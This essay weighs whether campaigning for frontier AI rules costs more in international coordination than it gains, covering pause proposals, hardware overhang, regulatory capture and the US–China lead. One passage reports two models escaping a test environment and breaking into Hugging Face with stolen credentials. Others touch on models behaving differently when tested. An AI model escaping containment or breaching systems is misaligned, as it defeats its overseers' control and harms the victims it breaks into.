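# Does pushing for AI safety regulation cost more in international coordination than it gains?

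## What do AI safety advocates ask for, and what does coordination cost?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, most of them in the United States and China. Some researchers, company employees and campaigners fear that these models could do catastrophic harm. In the worst case, they fear human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which they call existential risk. AI safety advocates are the people and groups who press governments for rules because of these fears. Their critics, some of whom share the fears, object that rules on frontier AI work only if rival countries follow them too, and that the sacrifices needed to get rivals to do so may outweigh the rules' benefits. Coordination cost means whatever countries and campaigners give up to get several countries under the same limits,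 including what they lose if the attempt fails.

Advocates turn to government because they do not expect companies to be careful enough on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a market failure. When harm falls on outsiders, arrives late or is hard to trace, the company responsible bears only part of the loss, so it has less reason to spend money on prevention. Competition makes this worse, since a developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that any of them could have slowed its own work at any time. But each was competing with the others, Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning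 stock-market listings, and the White House did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. The companies' proposals therefore relied on everyone slowing down together and, to some extent, on government rules.

A national law can solve that problem among companies in one country, but not between countries, where each government hesitates to slow its own developers if it thinks others will not slow theirs.

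Most experts who warn of extinction do not claim that it is likely. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a legal duty to act anyway under the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off measures against irreversible harm. But uncertainty also makes it easy to write a bad law. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this is why Anthropic, the AI company he runs, asked for little more than disclosure in earlier years. He says that nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that rules written too soon could have added paperwork while missing the real dangers.

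### From disclosure to a treaty

What advocates ask for ranges from paperwork to a worldwide halt, and the stronger demands generally need more help from abroad.

Transparency and incident reporting laws need the least international coordination, because no foreign government has to agree to them. They require developers to disclose their safety procedures and the tests they run, and to report serious safety incidents. Examples include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic supported. Developers that comply can keep training models about as fast as before.

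Some advocates go further and ask for mandatory testing and audits. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain compute threshold (compute is the chips and processing power used to train and run models). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. A country can impose these rules alone on models released in its own market. Amodei expects such rules to work better, and to burden companies less, if several governments adopt compatible standards. Anthropic would have to obey the rules, but it could afford compliance more easily than a small competitor, so his support is weaker evidence than it looks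 that the burden is light.

Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it starts. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a licensing bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. Companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute certain advanced models (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026), and a new cabinet-level department would inspect those models before release. Foreign rules matter more under licensing because a company that fails to get a licence has a motive to move the work to a place with looser rules, a practice called regulatory arbitrage.

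Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow without stopping their growth. Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026, for example, includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If a company waited this long for each of four generations of models, and could do nothing useful in the meantime, it would lose eight to twelve months to a foreign rival that never waited.

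A national pause halts development in one country. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on the most advanced systems until the new department had set safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports a broad definition, covering any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. In March, Sanders had proposed a less direct measure, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

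The last proposal, a global pause under a treaty, needs the most coordination. The Sanders–Casar bill would not create that treaty, but it would make it United States policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence around the world, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. More than two dozen academics have worked out a possible mechanism in more detail, which two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and would instead produce "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Because a handful of firms dominate the chip supply chain, the plan needs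 fewer signatures than a treaty among all nations, though every government that hosts one of those firms would have to agree.

The Sanders–Casar bill combines a licence, a national pause, a permanent ban and an instruction to negotiate abroad. These measures would have quite different effects on international coordination, so any harm has to be assessed separately for each. Advocates also disagree about how far to go. When Amodei published his outline, Casar replied that only a ban would be enough.

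### What countries gain and lose by coordinating

Bengio and colleagues set out both sides of international coordination in a document that makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel.

When each country makes its own AI rules, gaps open up between them. A model that a company builds in one country can cause harm in another, whose government had no say in how the company tested it. Companies can move to escape strict rules, and some governments lack the staff to supervise AI at all. Incompatible national standards also fragment markets and make safety measures less effective. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) similarly argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that only coordination among all the affected countries can control harm that crosses borders, and that differing national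 rules tend to conflict, which hurts anyone subject to more than one of them.

But coordination also limits national sovereignty. It leaves countries less room to try different rules and learn from the results. Negotiations can take a long time when governments have different priorities and values. A country may also lose the freedom to fit rules to its own economy, culture and institutions. Bengio and colleagues do not say whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, and they leave open whether, where and in what form countries should coordinate.

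Time and flexibility matter more for AI than for a technology that changes more slowly. Several existing schemes decide which models to regulate by the amount of compute used to train them. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now also improve a model by giving it more compute while it works on an answer, which a training threshold may miss. A legislature can amend an outdated threshold, though slowly, but if the threshold were in a treaty, every party would have to agree to the change.

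Softer agreements avoid some of this. Erdélyi and Goldsmith, drawing on the political scientists Abbott and Snidal, describe hard international law as precise, legally binding, and interpreted and enforced by a third party. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these points. Hard law makes promises more believable because it makes breaking them more damaging and discourages constant renegotiation, but this also makes a mistaken rule hard to remove. Governments that want a limit their rivals will trust therefore have to give up some of their freedom to correct it. A voluntary declaration preserves that freedom but gives rivals less reason to hold back.

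### Three outcomes, and who pays in each

A campaign for rules can end in one of three broad ways.

A push for regulation can fail and leave no new rule. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, but no pause followed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, in September 2024. The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress from the start, and Sanders now plans to revive it in January, as TechRadar reported in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

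A push for AI safety regulation can succeed in only one country. The state transparency laws are a mild case of this. A national pause that no other country joined would be a severe case. It would be a unilateral slowdown, in which limits bind one country's developers while developers elsewhere continue.

Alternatively, several rival countries can accept the same limits and keep to them. There is no such case for slowing frontier AI, because the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus noted.

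Critics list drawbacks in different areas. In the table, "lead" means the time by which one country's best models are ahead of a rival's.

| Cost | What someone gives up | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Officials spend years on talks and make concessions to win over reluctant governments. | In any serious attempt at an agreement, whether or not it succeeds |
| Verification and enforcement | Governments pay for inspections, open up some of their secrets and punish cheats. | Mainly when an agreement holds; a national law needs a smaller version |
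| Sovereignty and flexibility | A government can no longer change its own rules as it likes. | When an agreement holds |
| Lost lead | Developers who obey the limit lose ground to foreign rivals who do not. | When one country acts alone |
| Delayed benefits | New medicines and economic growth arrive later. | Most of all when an agreement holds, since nobody else fills the gap |
| Concentrated power | A regulator or a small group of states decides who may build the technology, and may abuse that position. | Under national licensing, and on a larger scale when an agreement holds |
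| Political goodwill | Advocates use up trust and attention that a smaller demand might have needed. | Mainly when the campaign fails |

The losses in the table can't sensibly be added together and attributed to advocacy, because some of them occur only under opposite conditions. A pause loses the United States its lead only if other countries carry on, while it delays new medicines for the whole world only if they stop too. If one side secretly breaks an agreement, the other slows down alone after also spending resources on the negotiations.

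The risk to a country's lead in AI also depends on how much advocates ask for. A reporting law in one country puts very little of that lead at risk, but a ten-year halt there could lose it altogether.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. These objections are easily confused, but they apply to different situations. If a pause is infeasible, the campaign for one fails, and neither democracies' lead nor AI's benefits are in much danger from it. The fear of authoritarian states applies when democracies stop and their rivals do not, while the lost benefits would be greatest if everybody paused. The objections can all be reasonable, but an argument for one does not establish the others.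 Amodei favours coordinated pacing, so he is not objecting to coordination as such.

The likelihood of each outcome matters as much as its severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause in the United States alone would shorten the country's lead by a year, and that a campaign has a one-in-fifty chance of causing such a pause. The expected loss from the campaign is then about a week. An advocate who discounts the loss this way must discount the pause's safety benefit by the same factor.

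In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) answers several worries held by people close to her. She thinks that too much regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little, and she counts badly designed rules as part of that small harm because they would mostly slow things down. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. These are fair answers to the worry about delayed benefits, but they are much weaker on the worry about losing a lead, because an accidental slowdown does little harm if everybody slows down and may do a lot if a rival does not. She adds that getting the public involved is not very dangerous, which is a claim about the campaign rather than about any law. Critics had already argued in 2023 that a campaign could make AI more dangerous even if it led to no rules.

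## How could pushing for regulation raise the risk it is meant to lower?

A campaign for AI rules could do some harm before any legislature acts. In the comments on the 2023 post *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, one reader worried that talk of regulation would draw attention to AI and lead more people to look for clever ways to improve it. Another feared that hobbyists would take more risks if they thought their chance to experiment was ending. Both effects look minor now. Companies already consider AI valuable enough to make what Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called the most expensive infrastructure bet in history.

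The larger worry is that campaigners win a rule that makes a catastrophe more likely. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability (the study of how models work internally) at the research group EleutherAI, made this case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She asked readers to judge the pause that governments would probably enact, which may look little like the one advocates would design. She argued that a worldwide pause is very unlikely because each country could gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. In her view, successful lobbying would therefore produce a pause only in the United States and perhaps some of its allies. AI development would then move to less careful places, computing power would build up and allow a sudden leap in AI capabilities when the pause ended, and safety researchers would have no new models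 to study.

Belrose also opposed a worldwide pause, but for a separate reason. She thought enforcing it could lead to tyranny. But she supported regulation that depends on tests for dangerous capabilities, and she found a general slowdown easier to defend than a moratorium. Her argument therefore barely applies to disclosure laws or mandatory testing.

### When only some countries pause

Belrose expected developers to get round a national pause in several ways. Companies could secretly train models on computers rented abroad. The least cautious researchers could join foreign laboratories, either in person or remotely. Governments that had not paused would try to attract investment during the pause. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the wider debate, Scott Alexander wrote that the pause would change nothing for the United States except that China would have caught up.

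This makes the world more dangerous only if the countries that carry on have enough chips and skilled people to reach the frontier, and if their developers are less careful than the ones that stopped. They must also be able to advance without the leaders, which is doubtful where foreign companies progress partly by copying American models. Belrose herself expected progress outside the pause to slow somewhat.

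Relocation looks easier than it did in 2023. Axios reported in July 2026 that American laboratories and policymakers feared losing their lead in AI to China, whose open-weight models were closing the gap. Anyone can download and run these models, so a developer who moves abroad to escape a national pause can now start from one of them instead of from nothing.

Another contributor to the 2023 debate objected that Belrose was attacking a straw man, because nobody wanted a temporary pause in a few countries for its own sake. In this contributor's account, national measures would be a stopgap while governments built a stronger international system. Governments would not start with a pause. They would first monitor compute, make clear that existing laws apply to AI and commit to building a common regime. Belrose replied that calling a national pause a stopgap does not mean a global one will follow.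 She expected advocates either to go ahead with too few countries or to back down and get no pause.

She was right to ask for more than a label. Anyone who proposes a stopgap should say how likely it is to lead to something better, and what happens if it doesn't. But the harms she described follow only if governments go ahead with too few partners; if they back down, the campaign has mostly wasted its effort.

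*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* (2026) argues that the United States would not pause unilaterally. Its national security establishment would strongly oppose such a pause, so the president would either veto it or try to negotiate an international one. A reply to that essay warned that developers shut out of the current approach might look for other routes to advanced AI, some of them deliberately hard to detect and less dependent on the multinational chip supply chain. A pause could then weaken the best means of enforcing a later agreement. Finding such a route would take a scientific breakthrough, though, and nobody can say how likely that is.

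As Belrose expected, neither the United States nor China has so far agreed to a common pause. Neither has paused alone either, so her forecasts about the effects of a partial pause remain untested.

### Hardware overhang

A pause on training larger models need not stop chipmakers from improving their chips. If chips keep improving, computing power accumulates during the pause, and developers can use it all at once when the pause ends. This buildup is called a hardware overhang. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

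She feared the overhang because she thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) came from sudden jumps in capability. When models improve in small steps, researchers can use a well-tested generation to help check the next one, and they can correct mistakes as they appear. After a large jump, they might get only one attempt.

On her figures, a six-month pause would increase what a dollar buys by about 15 per cent, and a two-year pause by about 74 per cent. These figures understate the problem, because companies can also keep buying chips, collecting data and improving their methods during the pause. They have every reason to do so if they know when the pause will end, but these investments are riskier if they expect to need a licence that the government may refuse.

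Advocates therefore proposed limits without a fixed end date, or limits that rise gradually. One commenter on Belrose's post suggested a ceiling of about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for training a model, doubling every year. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had taken about 2×10²⁵. The commenter then imagined that powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2030 from a training run of 10³⁰ operations. In that scenario, the commenter argued, a ceiling of 10²⁸ would delay powerful AI, few developers could evade the limit, and other countries would probably not overtake the United States. A ceiling of 10²³, well below what GPT-4 used, would cause many of the problems Belrose listed.

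However, nobody knows where to set the ceiling. Another commenter pointed out that a developer might connect dozens of models that each stay just under it. Belrose also doubted that politicians would lift a pause on a careful schedule. Belrose said that even a gradual end would give developers better hardware faster than they would have received it without the pause.

Belrose's assumption that pauses would leave out hardware was fair in 2023, when neither the open letter of that March nor the campaign group PauseAI asked for a halt to chip research, but it holds less well now. In 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre moratorium. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht expected it to crash the AI market and stop the progress that depends on that market. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, also from 2026, calls hardware the only physical choke point,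 partly because thieves can copy a model but not a data centre. Such measures would shrink the overhang, but a ban on data centres in the United States alone would also give companies a reason to build them elsewhere, which would worsen another problem Belrose raised.

She also predicted that existing models would keep improving during a training pause, because cheaper computing power could let them try more ideas and check their own answers. Developers now improve models this way. Improvement during a pause weakens the overhang argument, because it leaves a smaller jump in capabilities when the pause ends.

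### Whether safety researchers need stronger models

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Belrose thought it works by trial and error, with researchers watching a model misbehave, trying a correction and seeing what happens. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4, which she considered fairly well aligned already. As a warning, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on and, in her view, produced theories that helped very little and may have misled people.

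Several commenters thought this comparison unfair. Very few people worked on alignment in those years, and they did not know what kind of system advanced AI would be. By 2023 most researchers expected it to come from neural networks like GPT-4, so what they learned from GPT-4 should at least partly apply to later models. One commenter estimated that GPT-4 alone could supply hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of work. Belrose answered that she expected much poorer research, though not a return to pure theory.

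In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and other exploits to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One of Belrose's critics had written in 2023 that no AI system was then anywhere near able to act so independently. Researchers with only GPT-4 could have theorised about such a break-in but could not have watched a model carry one out, so the incident supports Belrose on this point.

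The Hugging Face break-in also counts against her belief that alignment was going well. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 per cent, largely because of how developers train neural networks. Developers can read and change every number inside a network, and training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the network's answers. She reasoned that a secret hostile plan would not improve the answers, so training would tend to remove it. Her critics replied that a developer can see all the numbers without knowing what they mean, and that a model may learn to play a pleasant character without adopting its goals. The break-in shows that training had failed to stop the two models from doing serious damage outside their test, though it does not prove that either had a hostile plan.

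Belrose's low estimate matters because a pause has less to offer if alignment is easy, which gives its side effects more weight. A commenter noticed that easy alignment should also make one of those side effects, a sudden jump in capability, less dangerous. Belrose's position makes most sense if alignment is easy when progress is smooth and hard when it is sudden. She believed something close to that, but someone who thinks alignment is hard in either case has much less reason to accept her conclusion.

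A pause that began now would also leave researchers with far better material than GPT-4. They could study models that have broken out of a test, and they might spend years finding out why. They would still miss any danger that appears only in stronger models. With or without a pause, outsiders could study the more capable of the two OpenAI models only if the company let them, because it was unreleased.

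People who have followed these events closely draw different lessons from them. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, written after the break-in, reports that researchers who had sounded optimistic a few months earlier became gloomier. Yet its author, who had favoured a pause, became more wary of one after talking to a contributor to Anima Labs.

### Four stories about bad rules

A pause is a blunt rule, and more detailed rules can go wrong in other ways. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, published in 2023 by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, contains four very short stories about how regulation could raise that risk. The writer did not expect all of them to happen, and some exclude one another. But if governments passed heavy regulation, the writer strongly expected the patterns behind more than one of them to appear. The United States has not passed such regulation,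 so the stories remain largely untested.

In the opening story, a safety researcher called Alice suspects that her company's new model has dangerous abilities that the standard checks missed. A federal agency is holding up the model's release because the model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. Alice's manager agrees that this flaw hardly matters, but the law requires the company to work on it, so he orders her to do that and drop her own investigation. Everyone knows the rules are out of date, but nobody has begun to change them.

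The story assumes that a company has a fixed amount of safety effort, so each hour spent on compliance is taken from work on real dangers. But a company could hire more people. Alice's investigation was also at risk before the agency interfered, because her manager's boss had been losing patience for weeks. She might have had to stop just as early without any regulation.

Aviation is a counterexample, because flying is extremely safe even though aircraft makers deal with slow regulators, outdated requirements and rules that favour large firms. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* uses aviation to argue the opposite, predicting that AI companies will pass off powerful new models as small updates to avoid costly approval, much as Boeing did with the 737 MAX 8. One reader accepted that the 737 MAX showed the regulator was compromised, but saw no reason to think that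 passengers would be safer without a regulator.

The four stories' author also answered the comparison by saying that people broadly agree about what makes a flight safe, whereas AI experts disagree about whether current methods lead to a harmless product or to everyone's death. A law passed during that dispute may enforce the opinion of whoever won a political fight, or one that everybody abandons two years later. This is a good reason to keep detailed technical tests out of statutes, but a weaker objection to having a regulator, which can replace a bad test faster than a legislature can.

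The story also applies unevenly to the rules that advocates have asked for since. State disclosure laws let companies describe their own safety procedures, so they don't force anyone in Alice's position to work on facial recognition. But companies may respond with promises too vague to break, a risk that *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* acknowledges while supporting such laws. Mandatory tests are closer to what 1a3orn feared. Companies can work toward passing them, and the tests reveal less when a model can tell it is being tested.

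In the next story, a small team wants computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work. The agency keeps refusing, while defence contractors and the biggest AI companies get approval for huge training runs. Those companies have long relationships with the government, and officials wrote the forms with companies like them in mind. One character explains that the agency has procedures but no goals, because the coalition that created it wanted incompatible things. 1a3orn cites a real parallel in American environmental law, which speeds up oil and gas projects with exemptions that many similar renewable projects don't get. The disclosure laws do not create this problem, because they don't require anyone to get permission to use computing power. A licensing system could create it, unless the system exempted small experiments and the experiments that matter were small enough to qualify.

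The story after that resembles Belrose's argument. A frightening film about AI leads the United States to shut down its AI companies and ban connecting more than a handful of advanced chips. Researchers leave for India and Australia, and China keeps working. Within one to four years AI is as dangerous as before, but countries that care less about safety now control it. Almost all the safety work done in the meantime is useless because Americans did it on models that were too weak. This outcome depends on those other countries continuing to get advanced chips. An American government frightened enough to close its own companies would probably try to cut off that supply too, and it already has export controls it could use.

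In the final story, by contrast, the rules make the leading companies too strong. Congress requires a licence to train large models, which wipes out powerful open-source AI in 2025. Customers have to buy from a few giants, whose profits double. Eventually three companies make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States and more or less dictate government policy. The forecast for 2025 was wrong. Congress passed no such law, and open-weight models were catching up with the leaders in 2026, though Congress could still introduce licensing.

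### Regulatory capture

That last story is an extreme case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, added that companies have better reasons than politicians to think about the future. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the farm's sale price, while a politician near the end of a term has no similar asset to protect. But a farmer who exhausts the soil bears the whole loss, and an AI company that caused a catastrophe would bear only part of the damage.

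Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied to Tabarrok that advocates already know how often regulation misfires, but want it anyway because they think the world is in even more danger without it. Richard Ngo, another participant, doubted that advocates had thought much about how capture could increase the risk. He also questioned the habit of supporting a bad option because the alternative looks hopeless. He argued that people who believe everything is doomed should be careful not to make things worse, since their best hope is that they are wrong.

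Kokotajlo told Ngo that he had called capture the most likely outcome and had seriously questioned whether his own work was helping. He particularly feared a pause that spared the big companies, the ones that most needed to stop. At a minimum, he wanted companies to report publicly what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could develop advanced AI in secret. He also thought companies would find a simple pause harder to bend to their own purposes than a complicated set of rules.

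The rule that is hardest for lobbyists to capture would also do the most damage if only one country adopted it. A detailed licensing system could reduce that country's lead by less, but it gives lobbyists much more to influence.

Even rules captured by the companies they regulate might slow AI down. Other readers of the 2023 post argued that compliance costs divert money from development and that expensive licences keep smaller companies from advancing the frontier. Someone who cares only about delay might accept captured rules for that reason. But the argument fails if the protected companies spend their extra profits on faster development, and people who also fear a few companies holding enormous power would still not want such rules.

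### Are careful developers slowed most?

Alexander also reported the argument that a badly enforced pause backfires by holding back the companies that care most about safety, since they are the most likely to obey it, while the others continue.

The objection is strong against voluntary restraint. In *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a 2026 discussion, one participant pointed out that METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, had not evaluated any version of xAI's Grok after Grok 4. If Anthropic stopped alone, developers whose models outsiders had examined less would take over part of the frontier. A law that courts enforce against everyone stops careless companies too, so a careful company is better off than if it had slowed down alone. No such court exists between countries, so much of the objection still applies there.

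A government can also put a careful company at a disadvantage by singling it out. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* reports that Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and that the company said others could already reproduce the vulnerability in rival systems. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order removed one developer's best products and left the danger in place. However, the order applied to a single company, so it is weak evidence about a law that binds all of them.

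Regulation could also raise risk by slowing the leading developer too early. Safety research probably becomes more productive as AI approaches dangerous capabilities, because researchers can then study systems close to the dangerous ones. A developer with a lead can use it at that stage to proceed carefully before rivals catch up. Suppose the leader is two years ahead and pauses for one year now, while its rival carries on. It will then reach the dangerous stage only one year ahead, having used the other year to study weaker models.

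This is a real loss only if the lead would have lasted that long and the leader would have used it for safety. The second condition is hard to believe, given how fiercely American companies compete.

If safety research is most useful in the last stretch before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, that is also a reason to pause then. Kokotajlo's initial guess was that a one-year pause right around its arrival would bring about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Pausing then would avoid the waste of stopping while models are still weak, but somebody would have to recognise the moment. Governments rarely pass a law within months, so they would need the power to stop development in advance. Some people inside the companies seem to want something similar. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that many signers of a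 July 2026 letter from AI company employees were worried about how the technology was advancing but did not want a pause. He said the companies wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party.

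## Would slowing down alone cost the United States its lead over China?

Critics most often warn that American developers would obey the limits while Chinese developers overtook them. The size of that danger depends on whether a policy only adds expense, as some safety rules do, or is designed to slow capabilities, as pacing is.

### How large is the lead?

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 distinguishes two meanings of "months behind": how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now, and how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Published figures usually give the first, because the second requires a forecast of each side's chips, talent and growth.

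Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates of the US lead rose and fell during 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the US government's AI testing centre judged in April that the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was about eight months behind. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat a flagship model that Anthropic had released a few weeks earlier in one popular ranking, and Axios suggested that the US lead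 might have collapsed. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might be growing to nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models.

Some of this movement comes from timing, because companies release models every few weeks or months and the measured gap jumps with each release. Release dates may also hide part of the American lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. By its author's personal estimate, this adds about two months to the lead.

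### Rules that add expense

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in late 2025, Scott Alexander tried to estimate what the milder safety laws would cost. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. Besides disclosure, these would mainly require the largest companies to protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties.

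Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and Alexander guessed that their annual budgets were $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, extra staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and they suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. He expected the next demands to be outside audits and chips that report their location, and he added perhaps another 1 per cent for these.

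Alexander believed that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China. If that would let American companies train a model ten times as big as China's best, the rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times. He thought a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the rules would shorten the American lead by three to six days. If he underestimated the cost of the rules fivefold, the lead would shrink by two weeks to a month.

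Rohit Krishnan accepted most of these premises but not the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he objected that a company cannot keep compliance separate from the rest of its work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but Krishnan thought it slowed the business by far more than that. He also expected rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the 2001 attacks.

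Alexander replied in the comments that he had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to cover this friction, and that Krishnan was therefore counting it twice. Krishnan answered that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while he himself saw it as a limit on how fast an organisation can move. A company that must wait for approval before each step can't get the time back by spending 2 per cent more on chips.

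Alexander relied on what a few unnamed employees told him, and Krishnan on a comparison with a company whose lost speed nobody has calculated, so neither had a measurement of the slowdown. Still, Alexander has the better case about the laws they were discussing. Another commenter on Strange Loop Canon pointed out that the leading AI companies already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily, and a law that requires what companies already do should not slow them much.

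Krishnan's objection is more convincing against stricter rules. Some of Alexander's readers thought that 1 per cent was far too low for the next round of rules. One wrote on Astral Codex Ten that location checks would require companies to redesign how they sell chips and run data centres. Another pointed to the common demand for a cap on training compute, which would hold companies back more as they install more chips. Alexander accepted that much stricter rules could one day slow American AI substantially, perhaps just as China overcomes its chip shortage.

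They also disagreed about how to count the possible futures. Krishnan listed five uncertainties, such as how hard alignment is and how quickly China catches up, and gave each four settings, which made 1,024 combinations. He had Anthropic's model Claude assign probabilities to them, without claiming that the result was accurate, and found many futures in which safety rules did more harm than good. Alexander agreed that regulation is probably useless or slightly harmful in most futures. But he thought it prevents extinction in a minority of futures, and that a tally should not give a 2 per cent delay the same weight as everybody's death. Krishnan doubted that the proposed rules would prevent extinction even in those futures.

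### Cutting compute

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful question about pacing is how far behind China would be if the United States slowed down. They divide China's AI capability into a part that comes from its own chips, talent and data and a part that comes from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its ability cheaply). An American slowdown would not affect the homegrown part but would leave Chinese companies less to take from the United States.

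In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined how far behind China would be if it could not follow the United States so closely. It started from the lag of about seven months that Epoch had observed and used estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China, which leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's figure.

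Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth 13 divided by four, or 3.25 months. By this rough calculation, halving American compute would cut the 13-month lead by 3.25 months. The effect on the actual gap depends on how much Chinese companies could still copy. The table shows two possibilities, which are calculated from this simplifying assumption and are not forecasts.

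| American compute | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying still recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | about 4.9 months |
| Cut to a quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |

Copying would probably recover less as the gap narrowed, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. That makes the last column more plausible for deep cuts. It also fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that restrictions on compute or research methods would eliminate a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

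However, the time gained by doubling compute is uncertain. Alexander's figure of one to two years for a tenfold compute advantage implies 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At 7.2 months, halving American compute could erase the whole visible lead if Chinese companies kept copying as successfully as before.

ChinaTalk's figures aren't entirely consistent either. If unreleased models give American companies another two months of lead, the true gap is about nine months. Compute alone should produce a gap of 13 months, so copying of every kind would narrow it by only about four. Yet ChinaTalk suspects that copying narrows the gap by more than 6.5 months, because Chinese companies also benefit from theft, published research and training data that gets cheaper after a few months. Either compute gives the United States a longer lead than the institute calculated, or copying helps China less than ChinaTalk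 believes.

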